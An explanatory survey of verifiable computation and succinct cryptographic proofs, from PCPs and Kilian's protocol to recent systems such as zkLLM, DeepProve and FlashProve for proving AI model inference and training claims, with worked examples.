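# Verifiable computation and succinct proofs for checking claims about AI training

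## The first short proofs of long computations, 1992 to 2010

Verifiable computation is the branch of cryptography concerned with checking someone else's computation without redoing it. The prover runs the computation and supplies the result with a proof that it is correct. The verifier checks the proof, which must take far less work than the original computation to be worthwhile. Most of the theory predates modern machine learning. Its inventors were thinking about mathematical statements and, later, about computations outsourced to remote servers.

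AI training poses the same problem. A developer says that it trained a model on certain data, with a certain procedure, for a certain number of steps. A regulator who wants to check this cannot repeat the run, which may have occupied thousands of chips for months. The regulator also cannot inspect the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, because the developer guards them as a trade secret. Regulators have reason to doubt such claims. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of work that joins the two fields, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note that organisations quite often claim to run one program while running, or being suspected of running, another.

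### The basic terms

A proof system must be complete and sound. It is complete if the verifier accepts a true statement from an honest prover. It is sound if the verifier has only a negligible chance of accepting a false statement, whatever the prover does. A proof in the strict sense is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, while an argument is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Arguments have this limit because acceptable "proofs" of false statements exist, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computation.

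Cryptographers use arguments, which hold only against provers with limited computing power, because they have no good alternative. If general statements had short, quickly checked proofs that held against unlimited provers, conjectures that most complexity theorists believe would be false. The limitation matters little in practice. Micali (2000) remarks in *Computationally Sound Proofs* that no physical prover will complete 2^1000 steps in the lifetime of the human race. An argument is called succinct if it is much shorter than the computation and much faster to check than the computation is to run, though people often call succinct arguments proofs as well.

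A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it beyond the truth of the statement. A system can have this property without being succinct, and vice versa. Allen and colleagues complain that people in the cryptocurrency business often say "ZK" when they only mean succinct. The distinction matters for training because succinctness lets a verifier check months of computing quickly, while zero knowledge keeps the weights secret.

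The last tool is the commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes a large piece of data and lets its owner open parts of it later. The usual way to make one is with a Merkle tree, which needs a hash function. This function turns an input of any length into a short string (32 bytes, say), and nobody can feasibly find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same output. The owner writes the entries of a long list at the leaves of a binary tree, then fills in each higher node with the hash of its two children joined. The value at the top, the root, is the commitment.

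To open one entry, the owner reveals it along with the values beside the path from that leaf to the root. With eight entries, opening the fourth requires three such values: the third entry, the hash covering entries one and two, and the hash covering entries five to eight. The verifier recomputes the hashes upward and compares the result with the root. Anyone who could open the same position to two different values would have found a collision.

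Commitments let a developer state a claim about training without revealing the data or weights. The developer claims to know a dataset that opens one root and weights that open another, such that running a given program on the data yields the weights. The witness for the claim is everything private that makes it true, including every intermediate result of the run. A proof that a suitable dataset and weights merely exist would be worthless, because a 32-byte root has an enormous number of possible openings and some that fit will almost always exist. The verifier therefore needs knowledge soundness. *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024) defines its failure as the chance that a prover convinces the verifier while an extractor, a procedure with access to that prover, fails to recover a valid witness.

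### Probabilistically checkable proofs

Spot-checking the plain record of a long computation is unreliable. If one step in 2^40 (about a trillion) is false, a verifier who checks 384 random steps has about one chance in three billion of finding it. A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) avoids this problem by rewriting the record in a longer, redundant form in which a false claim causes errors almost everywhere.

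The redundancy comes from polynomials. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and two different polynomials of degree d agree in at most d points. So if the prover fits a polynomial through the values in the record and writes down its value at many more points than d, changing a single entry of the record changes nearly the whole string. The prover could also write down a string that encodes no such polynomial. A PCP verifier has to test for this too, and guarding against it is the hard part of the theory.

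Two groups independently developed such constructions in the early 1990s. In the version Micali uses, the verifier reads a number of symbols that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the string's length, and it rejects a false claim with probability at least one half. Later refinements reduced this to three symbols per test.

A PCP by itself does not give a short proof. The verifier needs random access to a string that the prover can no longer alter, and Micali explains why neither obvious way of using a PCP provides this. If the prover sends the whole string, the verifier has to receive every symbol to know which is which, and the string is longer than the original record. If the prover keeps the string and only answers questions about it, a dishonest prover can make up each answer to suit the question and succeed every time.

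### Kilian's protocol

Joe Kilian supplied this in 1992, in *A note on efficient zero-knowledge proofs and arguments*, by putting the PCP under a Merkle tree. Micali records that he had found essentially the same construction independently before Kilian's paper appeared, but had not written it up. Leaving zero knowledge aside, the protocol takes four messages:

1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a suitable family and sends its description. The prover therefore cannot arrive with collisions prepared in advance.
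2. The prover encodes the record of the computation as a PCP, builds a Merkle tree over it and sends the root.
3. The verifier sends random bits, which determine the positions that the PCP test will read.
4. The prover sends the symbols at those positions, each with its path to the root. The verifier accepts if every path leads to the root and the PCP test passes on the opened symbols.

The prover must send the root before learning which positions will be checked. Otherwise, it could fill in those positions correctly, put arbitrary values everywhere else, and still pass every check.

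The prover sends little data even when the PCP is long. For example, suppose a PCP has 2^40 symbols, and each round of testing reads three symbols and misses a false claim at most half the time. After 128 independent rounds, the chance of missing it is at most 2^-128. The prover has to open 128 × 3 = 384 positions. The tree has 40 levels above the leaves, so each path holds 40 hashes of 32 bytes. The paths total 384 × 40 × 32 = 491,520 bytes, or about 0.49 megabytes, and the opened symbols add very little to that.

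The PCP would take up about 1.1 terabytes at one byte per symbol, more than two million times as much data as the prover sends. Doubling the length of the PCP adds one hash to each path, or about 12 kilobytes in total. The verifier has to compute about 15,000 hashes to check the paths, which a laptop can do easily. The prover has to compute about a trillion hashes to build the tree, in addition to doing the original computation and the encoding.

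Kilian argued only informally that the protocol is secure, and its precise security guarantee is still not settled. The standard analysis works by rewinding a cheating prover to the moment after it sent the root and asking it new questions until its answers cover nearly the whole PCP. Either the answers form a string that would pass the test, which is impossible if the statement is false, or the prover has opened some position in two different ways and so produced a hash collision.

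Rewinding takes time, which weakens the guarantee. Chiesa and colleagues proved the tightest bounds so far. If ℓ is the length of the PCP, t the cheater's running time and λ the number of bits in a hash, the hash function adds roughly ℓ^(2/3) × (t²/2^λ)^(1/3) to the error of the PCP. An analysis that treats the hash function as ideal adds only t²/2^λ. For the example above and a cheater with 2^60 steps, the rewinding bound is about 2^-19, ignoring constants. With an ideal hash function, the hash adds 2^-136 and the total stays near 2^-128. The gap comes from the analysis, and the obvious attacks succeed with probability no higher than about 2^-128. But anyone who quotes 128-bit security for such a proof is assuming that the hash function is ideal.

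Kilian's full protocol is more elaborate than these four messages because a zero-knowledge version has to mask the opened symbols, which could otherwise reveal parts of the witness.

### Removing the verifier's questions

An interactive protocol works well when the prover and verifier are both present. It is less useful to a regulator who wants to show the evidence to a court, because an outsider reading the transcript cannot tell whether the verifier chose the questions at random or agreed on them with the prover beforehand.

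Micali's CS proofs (for "computationally sound"), first published in 1994, remove the need for the prover and verifier to interact. The prover builds the PCP and the Merkle tree as before, then feeds the statement and the root into a second hash function and uses the output in place of the verifier's random bits. It opens the positions those bits select and publishes the root, the symbols and the paths as one string. Anyone can recompute the hash, see which positions the prover had to open, and check them. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had used the same trick in the 1980s to turn an identification protocol into a digital signature, and cryptographers call it the Fiat–Shamir step.

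Micali also widened the range of statements a proof can cover. In Kilian's setting, the prover is given a witness at the start. A CS proof concerns a statement of the form "program M, run on input x, outputs y after exactly t steps", and the prover gets its witness by running M and keeping the full history. The time to check the proof depends on the length of the statement and grows only as a power of the logarithm of t. A training run fits this form well, with the training code as M, the data and starting weights as x, and the final weights as y.

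Removing the interaction means the proof needs a much smaller chance of error. Suppose the verifier runs only 20 rounds, so that a false claim passes about once in a million attempts. That may be good enough in an interactive proof, because a cheater who fails once is caught. With the Fiat–Shamir step, nobody sees the failures. The cheater can change one unimportant symbol, recompute the 40 hashes above it to get a new root and so a new set of positions, and repeat until the positions miss the faults. An ordinary computer can make a million tries quickly. In general, a cheater needs about 2^k private tries to get past an error of 2^-k. The example used 128 rounds because even a machine making a billion billion tries per second would then need around ten trillion years.

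The proof that this works rests on the random oracle model, which assumes that the hash function behaves like a random function that every party can consult but nobody can predict. No real hash function is like that, since each one is a short, public program. Micali separately conjectures that a real function can replace the oracle. This is not true in general. *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai and Vadhan, 2010) cites results showing that the replacement can fail, including for the Fiat–Shamir step itself. In 2025, researchers found that a standard proof system is unsound under this step, although the cryptographer Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, considers the circumstances highly contrived and expects no practical break.

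The idealising assumption is hard to remove. Parno, Raykova and Vaikuntanathan's *How to Delegate and Verify in Public* cites a result by Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs that no security proof of the usual kind can base CS proofs on a falsifiable assumption, which is roughly one whose failure an efficient test could expose. People who use CS proofs accept the idealisation for this reason.

### A different route: Gennaro, Gentry and Parno

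In 2010 Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry and Bryan Parno published *Non-interactive Verifiable Computing*, which gave the field its formal definition of verifiable computation and a scheme that does not use PCPs. They were designing for a client with a weak device who wants a server to compute the same function on many inputs.

The scheme starts from a garbled circuit, a technique that Andrew Yao invented in the 1980s. The client writes the function as a circuit of logic gates and gives every wire two random keys, one standing for 0 and one for 1. It encrypts each gate's table so that one key for each incoming wire unlocks exactly one key for the outgoing wire. The client then sends the keys that match its input, the server works through the circuit and returns the output keys, and the client checks that each is one of the two valid keys for its wire, as Choi, Katz and colleagues describe in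 *Multi-Client Non-Interactive Verifiable Computation*. To report a wrong bit, the server would have to guess a random key it doesn't have.

This works for only one input, because a second would give the server both keys for some wires and let it cheat. The 2010 paper solves this with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows anyone to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Gentry had found the first plausible construction the year before. For each input, the client makes a new encryption key and uses it to encrypt the wire keys before sending them. The server evaluates the garbled circuit on the encrypted keys and returns encrypted output keys. It never sees a wire key, so the client can reuse the same circuit. The server also learns neither the input nor the output.

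The client must first build the garbled circuit, which takes at least as much work as computing the function once, and the server has to store a public key as large as the circuit. After that, each input takes the client very little work. The scheme therefore suits a clinic that runs one analysis on thousands of patients, but it saves no work for a client that needs the function only once.

Checking also requires the client's secret key, so nobody else can do it, and the client has to hide its verdicts. The server can compute anything under the encryption, so it can prepare an answer that is valid if some bit of a secret wire key is 0 and invalid if the bit is 1. If it then learns whether the client accepted, it has learned the bit, and enough such bits break the scheme. Parno and colleagues call this the rejection problem. The client can keep rejections secret, stop dealing with a server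 after one bad answer, as Choi and colleagues suggest, or discard the circuit and repeat the setup. Chung and colleagues made repeating the setup easier by reducing the client's share of the work, but their version requires a four-message exchange with a powerful helper and still needs the secret key. The original security proof was also flawed for inputs that depend on the garbled circuit, and Choi and colleagues had to make an extra assumption about garbling to cover that case.

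Nearly all of these features are poorly suited to training. A developer carries out a given large run once, so the setup work can't be spread over later checks, and a regulator able to build a garbled circuit for the whole run could about as easily repeat the run. A regulator can hardly keep its rejections secret from the developer it regulates. The scheme also hides the client's input from the server, whereas in training the prover holds the data and weights and wants to hide them from the verifier.

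Kilian's and Micali's constructions let the prover commit to its own secrets, and a CS proof is a single string that any number of people can check without a key. Later proofs of training therefore build on these constructions, mostly through SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge, sent as one message). Many SNARKs replace the classical PCP with more efficient tools such as sumcheck, a protocol for checking very large sums. This was necessary because the early theory guaranteed only that the prover's work would be polynomial in the length of the computation, and for the PCPs of the 1990s that was far too much work to attempt.

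## Practical proof systems and proofs of model inference, 2011 to 2026

For two decades, succinct arguments were almost entirely theoretical. In 2011 Nir Bitansky, Ran Canetti, Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer formally defined the SNARK, the kind of argument that most later software is designed to produce. Two years later Bryan Parno and three co-authors released Pinocchio, a compiler that turned ordinary C programs into provable statements. Its proofs were 288 bytes long, and a verifier could typically check one in about ten milliseconds.

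### The main proof systems and what they assume

Pinocchio checks a computation by testing polynomials at one secret point. It writes the program as a long list of equations and combines them into polynomials that satisfy a single condition exactly when every equation holds. Beforehand, a setup procedure picks a random number s and publishes its powers encoded as points on an elliptic curve. Recovering s from these points is infeasible, but the prover can add them together to get the encoded values of its polynomials at s. The verifier then uses a pairing, a function available on certain curves, to multiply two encoded values and check that the condition holds at s. Jens Groth's 2016 version cut the proof to three curve points, or 128 to 192 bytes on the usual curves, however long the computation.

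Groth's scheme needs a fresh setup for every program, and anyone who keeps s afterwards can forge a proof of any statement. Developers usually have many people contribute randomness, which keeps the setup safe as long as at least one of them destroys their share. Groth proved soundness in the generic group model, an idealisation, like the random oracle, which assumes that a cheater uses the curve only through its addition and pairing operations. Anyone who can compute discrete logarithms on the curve, as a large quantum computer could, can also break the scheme.

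Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a different approach, now called GKR, in 2008. It treats a computation as a stack of layers, each using only the outputs of the layer below. The prover starts with a claim about the final outputs and uses sumcheck to reduce it to a claim about the next layer down at a random point. This repeats until the claim concerns only the inputs, which the verifier can check directly. The prover does not need to commit to the layers in between.

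The basic GKR protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but only for computations without a secret witness. The verifier's work grows with the number of layers. A developer with secret weights has to add a commitment, and also the Fiat–Shamir step if the proof is to be a single message. Each addition relies on its own assumption. In 2025, researchers found that a GKR-type proof system was unsound under Fiat–Shamir.

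Hash-based systems descend most directly from Kilian's protocol. They keep its Merkle tree but replace the PCP with an interactive oracle proof, in which the prover sends encoded data over several rounds and the verifier asks random questions in between. Producing the encoding then takes far less computation. These systems need no secret setup, and their security depends only on the hash function, which must resist collisions and, after the Fiat–Shamir step, behave like a random oracle. Cryptographers call them plausibly post-quantum because no known quantum algorithm breaks a good hash function with a long enough output.

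Designers can mix these parts. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) ran a GKR prover with different commitments on one block of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Switching from elliptic curves to hashes made the proof about seven times larger, at around 6.5 megabytes, but cut checking time from about 6 seconds to 2.4 and proving time by a third. The two versions also used different number systems, so the commitment may not account for the whole difference. Most provers that can handle large models combine sumcheck with elliptic-curve commitments, so they depend on the curves staying secure.

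### The December 2026 findings on deployed cryptography

That dependence matters for evidence a regulator may want to rely on years later. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. They do not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

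Government agencies have added little detail. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency considers the discovery new and valid, and that it concerns algorithms now in use. Three days before the companies' statement, the US National Security Agency had urged a faster move to post-quantum standards for the most sensitive American networks. According to Bloomingbit's December summary of a Financial Times report, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

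Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the findings affect the elliptic curves used in proofs. Hash-based proofs are somewhat more trustworthy, since one of the post-quantum standards is a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions.

If someone broke a curve, they could forge proofs of false statements and open an old commitment to reveal weights that did not exist when the developer published the commitment. A proof that a regulator had received and dated before the break would still be valid evidence, provided nobody had broken the curve earlier in secret, but an undated proof from a developer's archive would not. The secrecy of the weights would be safer, because Groth's proofs hide the witness even from an attacker with unlimited computing power.

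### Turning a network into a provable statement

Proof systems work in a finite field, usually the whole numbers modulo a large prime, where addition and multiplication are exact. Neural networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of almost every step, so the developer first converts the model to integers.

Multiplying a weight of 0.7312 and an input of 1.25 each by 256 and rounding gives 187 and 320, whose product is 59,840. This product has been scaled by 256 twice, so the prover divides it by 256 and rounds to 234, which represents 0.914. To prove the rounding as well, the prover supplies the remainder, −64, and shows that 59,840 = 256 × 234 − 64 and that the remainder lies between −128 and 127.

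Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and checking a matrix product is much easier than computing one. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple random test for this in 1977. Suppose someone claims that A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[5,6],[7,8]] have the product C = [[19,22],[43,50]]. The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1,2), and computes:

- Br = (17, 23)
- A(Br) = (63, 143)
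- Cr = (63, 143)

The last two agree, so C passes. If the bottom-right entry of C were 51, Cr would be (63, 145) and C would fail the test. A wrong C can pass only if r happens to cancel the error, and the chance of this is at most 1/p when the verifier draws the entries of r at random from a field of p elements.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Ordinary multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 1.4×10^11, operations. Freivalds' test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 3 × 2 × 4,096², or 10^8, operations.

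Freivalds' verifier has to see all three matrices, however, and a developer will not hand over its weights. Sumcheck removes this requirement. It proves the total of a polynomial over every combination of zeros and ones for its variables. For example, g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy takes the values 0, 2, 3 and 6 at the four combinations, for a total of 11. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The prover sums over y only and sends the result, 5x + 3. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 3 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 11.
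2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4. Since 5 × 4 + 3 = 23, the values of g(4, y) at y = 0 and y = 1 should add up to 23.
3. The prover sends g(4, y) = 7y + 8, which gives 8 and 15, as it should.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 10, and checks that g(4, 10) really is 78.

A prover who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a different polynomial in the first step, such as 6x + 3, which agrees with the true one only at x = 0. At x = 4 it gives 27 instead of 23, so the prover must defend another false claim in the next round. In a large field, the chance that the random point chosen in any round is one where the false and true polynomials agree is negligible.

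Each entry of the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices A and B is a sum of 4,096 (2^12) terms, so sumcheck takes 12 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs only one value from each of the polynomials that encode A and B. If B contains the secret weights, the prover opens its commitment at that single point, and a zero-knowledge version hides even that value. Xia and colleagues note that the prover's extra work is proportional to the size of the matrices, far less than the work of multiplying them.

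Sumcheck does not suit the non-linear functions between the multiplications, such as the exponentials that turn a model's scores into probabilities. The prover and verifier instead agree on a table of every valid input-output pair for each function, which has 256 rows for an 8-bit input. A lookup argument then proves that every pair the model used appears in the table.

The LogUp version compresses each pair the model used into a number f and each table row into a number t. At a random point X, it checks that the sum of 1/(X − f) over all uses equals the sum of m/(X − t) over all rows, where m is how many times the model used that row. If a pair is not in the table, its term has no match in the other sum, so the two sums will almost certainly differ. The amount of computation grows with the number of lookups and the size of the table.

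### Why proving is slow

Xia and colleagues trace the prover's overhead to four sources. The first is field arithmetic. AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Elliptic-curve systems need numbers of about 256 bits, and multiplying two of them takes many smaller multiplications. Newer systems use fields of 31 to 64 bits, but until recently no prover used tensor cores, the GPU units that perform most AI computation.

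The witness is the second source. An ordinary run can discard intermediate results, but a proof has to account for all of them. To prove one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to a fixed model, a prover for a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The prover can run on an 80-gigabyte card only because it handles one layer at a time.

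Committing to all this data is also slow. One hash-based scheme took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to a single polynomial of 2^28 coefficients, only about 1.1 gigabytes of data, and prove its value.

The fourth overhead is memory and data movement, and memory tends to run out before data movement takes much time. Xia and colleagues found that moving data took at most 8 percent of proving time in the systems where they measured it. But a fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte card has, though it finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte card.

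They also found that the slowest step varies between systems. In zkLLM, a prover for large language models, opening commitments took the most time for a 1,024-token input, at 36 percent of the total. At 2,048 tokens, producing the witness took the most, at 44 percent. In another prover the sumchecks took 80 to 85 percent of the time, and in a third the commitments took 56 percent.

This makes proving hard to speed up. One GPU design made sumcheck about eight times faster but the whole proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster, because the commitment became the bottleneck. Xia and colleagues also tried four engineering improvements on zkLLM, which together reduced the proving time for one layer from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. They caution that this result does not show a limit on what better software could achieve.

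### Inference proofs from zkLLM to FlashProve

zkLLM, published in 2024, was an early proof system for language models of useful size. Its authors reported 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, on a single Nvidia A100 GPU. That is about 0.39 seconds per token, and the proof was under 200 kilobytes. Such a pass only reads a given text. A model writing 2,048 tokens of its own makes a new pass for each one.

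Xia and colleagues' own run was slower. One layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took 47.8 seconds, from which they estimate about 25.5 minutes for all 32 layers. Their hardware and code differed from the original, so this is not a failed replication. More worryingly, the proof in the reworked code they used was not tied to the values of the weights, so altered weights still passed the check, which a proof of inference is supposed to prevent.

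zkGPT followed in 2025 with a much smaller model, GPT-2, and needed 21.8 seconds per inference on a server without a GPU. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token, and say that zkLLM covers only specific components of inference. They are describing competitors, but their own system does go further, because it proves a whole generated reply.

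DeepProve proves that a model generated a reply by showing that each token in the finished text is the one the model would have produced at that position. Proving the generation loop directly would require either a statement whose size grows with the square of the reply's length or computationally heavy modelling of computer memory. Gailly and colleagues report proving 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to as much as 1,855.

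In outside testing, DeepProve's speed was fairly close to what its developers reported. Xia and colleagues measured 57 tokens per minute at one setting, compared with the reported 64. DeepProve's memory use is a bigger obstacle. For Gemma 3, it needed 60 gigabytes of main memory for a 64-token input and 260 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens, and a 7-billion-parameter model failed in every configuration the researchers tried.

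In August 2026 the company Attestable reported a much faster rate on its blog, 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one Nvidia H100. Attestable ran the benchmark itself and labels the results alpha, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, works on the largest model in this group. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The test model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only about 17 billion of them. The proof covers the parts of the network that ran and the choice of those parts, without revealing which ones they were.

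杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, reports that the system is hash-based, using BLAKE2 and no elliptic curves, and runs about 2,000 sumchecks per request. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Each request has an 18.78-megabyte proof, which takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one.

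Anthropic's headline proving rate is about 110 tokens per second on one H100, but this counts every token in the text, including the prompt. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, explains the figure from the technical report. Each request has a window of 1,024 tokens, and the prover finished a batch of 24 requests in about 223 seconds. In this main test, each proof checked only one output token, the first after the prompt, so the system checked about one output token every nine seconds.

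The team also tested proofs that checked every token of the reply, and found no measurable increase in proving time. This makes sense because one pass over the window computes the model's scores at every position anyway. The rate was about 39 checked reply tokens per second, which is the fairest figure for a user who wants a whole answer verified.

| System | Model | Reported proving cost | Hardware | Basis |
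|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13B parameters | 0.39 s per token read | One A100 GPU | Authors' measurement |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 21.8 s per inference | Server processor | Authors' measurement |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2; Gemma 3 (270M) | 0.34 s; 0.70 s per token | Server processors | Authors' measurement; similar rate in Xia and colleagues' test |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.019 s per token | One H100 GPU | Company benchmark |
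| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick (400B, 17B active) | 0.009 s per window token; 0.026 s per checked reply token | One H100 GPU | Developer's measurement, public code |

The systems differ in hardware, security level and what they prove, so these figures are better evidence of a trend than of how the systems rank. The same caution applies to FlashProve's lead over VerInf, the only earlier system to prove Maverick. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, but it ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine. Its proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check.

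FlashProve still used 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference in the batch test and about 94 times at the heaviest load, a range Anthropic rounds to 70 to 95. The baseline was vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and 孙 specifies that it covered only prefill, the stage in which the model reads a text in one pass. Writing a reply token by token usually takes more GPU time than reading the same text, so the overhead would probably be lower relative to a service that also writes replies.

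A provider could not yet attach these proofs to an ordinary chat service. The 1,024-token window must hold both the prompt and the reply, and many real requests are far longer. (Attestable states a limit of 16,000 tokens.) FlashProve also proves an integer version of the model, made from public 4-bit weights, while the comparison service ran in 8-bit floating point. Small numerical differences can change which token scores highest, so an honest provider that serves one version and proves the other could fail the check.

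The tests also confirmed only that a token had the highest score. Most chat services pick tokens partly at random, so a proof for them would also have to fix the source of the randomness. Because the provider sends the reply before proving it, a user may act on a tampered answer before the check fails.

Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system, and the team wrote machine-checked proofs of its main security properties in the Lean language. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly, and that nobody has formally verified the prover. An error in the prover should not cause a false statement to be accepted, because soundness depends on the verifier, but it could leak information about the weights, which the prover is responsible for hiding. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*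 (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's description of the work as "intermediate progress".

A valid proof of inference does not show how good the committed model is or how large it effectively is. Xia and colleagues point out that a provider can keep a model's architecture and parameter count but choose weights that make it behave like a much smaller one. The proof would still be valid, because the committed weights did produce the answer.

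## Proofs about how a model was trained, 2021 to 2026

A proof of inference shows that an answer was computed with the committed weights, but it doesn't show how those weights were trained. The developer may have used data it had promised to leave out, for example. Claims about training come in three kinds, and each needs a different proof.

An execution claim states that a given algorithm, run on a committed dataset, produced the committed weights. A property claim states that the run or its data met some condition, for example that the dataset contains none of a publisher's photographs. An outcome claim states that the finished model reaches a certain score on a test.

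A regulator can't learn anything about the data from an outcome claim, since a model trained on stolen books may score very well. An execution claim can be true even if someone has poisoned the dataset. Most property claims about data are of little use without an execution claim, because a developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on a different one.

### Proof-of-learning

The simplest way to check an execution claim is to repeat part of the run. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a log that makes this possible. They intended it for settling disputes over who owns a model and for checking work that a developer has run on other people's machines.

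During training, the developer saves the weights every k steps. For every step it also records which data points were in the batch, a hash of those points, and settings such as the learning rate. It encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date. The verifier then works as follows:

1. It checks the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test shows whether they fit the stated distribution. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own log. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and present the stolen weights as a lucky start.
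2. For each epoch (one pass through the dataset), it measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints and selects the Q largest moves.
3. For each selected move, it loads the earlier checkpoint, obtains the data, checks the hashes and re-runs the k steps.
4. It accepts the log if every result lies within a distance δ of the next saved checkpoint.

Jia and colleagues select the largest updates because honest updates tend to be small, whereas a forger who joins unrelated checkpoints creates at least one large jump.

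Suppose a run has 10 epochs of 1,000 steps, the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the verifier checks two of the intervals between checkpoints in each epoch. The verifier then re-runs 2,000 of the 10,000 steps. The developer has to keep 100 checkpoints, which take up 1.4 terabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight. This adds little to the cost of training, since developers save checkpoints anyway.

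Privacy is a bigger problem. A developer with a secret dataset can reveal only the data used in the re-run steps, but each epoch shuffles the data, so those steps use different data each time. By Jia and colleagues' formula, the verifier in this example should expect to see 1 − (1 − 0.2)^10, or 89 percent, of the dataset. The verifier also sees the weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes using these logs to check that a developer trained only on data from a public trust, but warns that commercial developers may hesitate to share so much information.

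The tolerance δ is necessary because two honest runs of the same steps on different GPUs give slightly different weights. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded down, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs of different types add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the rounding differences build up over thousands of steps.

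The right δ depends on the hardware, the model, the dataset and the checkpoint interval. Jia and colleagues suggest setting it to the average size of a few gradient updates. That would let a cheater shift the weights by about the size of one honest update in every interval the verifier re-runs. In the intervals the verifier skips, the cheater could shift them further, as long as the shift was not among the largest.

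Later work found false logs that pass the check and take little computation to produce. It remains open whether any check that relies on sampled steps and a tolerance can rule out such forgeries, because the original security argument covers only certain ways of forging. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) raise a separate objection in *zkDL*. Proof-of-learning is designed to make forgery take at least as much computation as training, which does not deter a developer who is willing to do that much computation to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

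### Testing the data and replaying the run exactly

Two later schemes also check execution claims without a cryptographic proof of the computation. The first, from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), focuses on which data produced the weights. It relies on the fact that a model temporarily overfits to the data it has just seen. The verifier runs a checkpoint on the data that the developer says came just before it and looks for an unusually low loss (the measure of error that training reduces). If the developer used other data, this dip in loss should be missing.

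They also have the developer commit in advance to the random seed, which determines every random choice in the run, so that the developer can't try many seeds until one supports a false account of the training. In experiments, their checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature, but this doesn't guarantee that they would catch new ones. The overfitting test alone also can't rule out extra, unlisted data. To run it, the verifier has to evaluate the checkpoints on the training data, so the developer has to expose both.

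*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the tolerance instead. The developer computes in higher precision than it needs and rounds after each intermediate step, which usually removes small differences between GPUs. Values close to a rounding boundary can still end up different. If the target were whole numbers, 3.4999 on one GPU would round to 3, and 3.5001 on another would round to 4. In these cases the developer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

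The method gave exactly the same weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, both for full training and for fine-tuning, with an image model of 23 million parameters and GPT-2 with 117 million. A single differing bit is therefore evidence of a fault, so a cheater has no margin of error to exploit. However, the auditor needs enough computing power to repeat the run and everything else required to do it, including the data and the starting weights. The method is called optimistic because people accept the developer's result unless an auditor contests it. It suits a customer that has outsourced training on its own data much better than a regulator dealing with a secretive laboratory.

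### What a training proof adds to an inference proof

A zero-knowledge proof of training supports the claim that a specified training algorithm was run, without revealing the data or weights to the verifier. Garg, Goel and colleagues formally defined the concept in 2023 in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. The verifier knows the algorithm, including the architecture, batch size, learning rate and number of steps.

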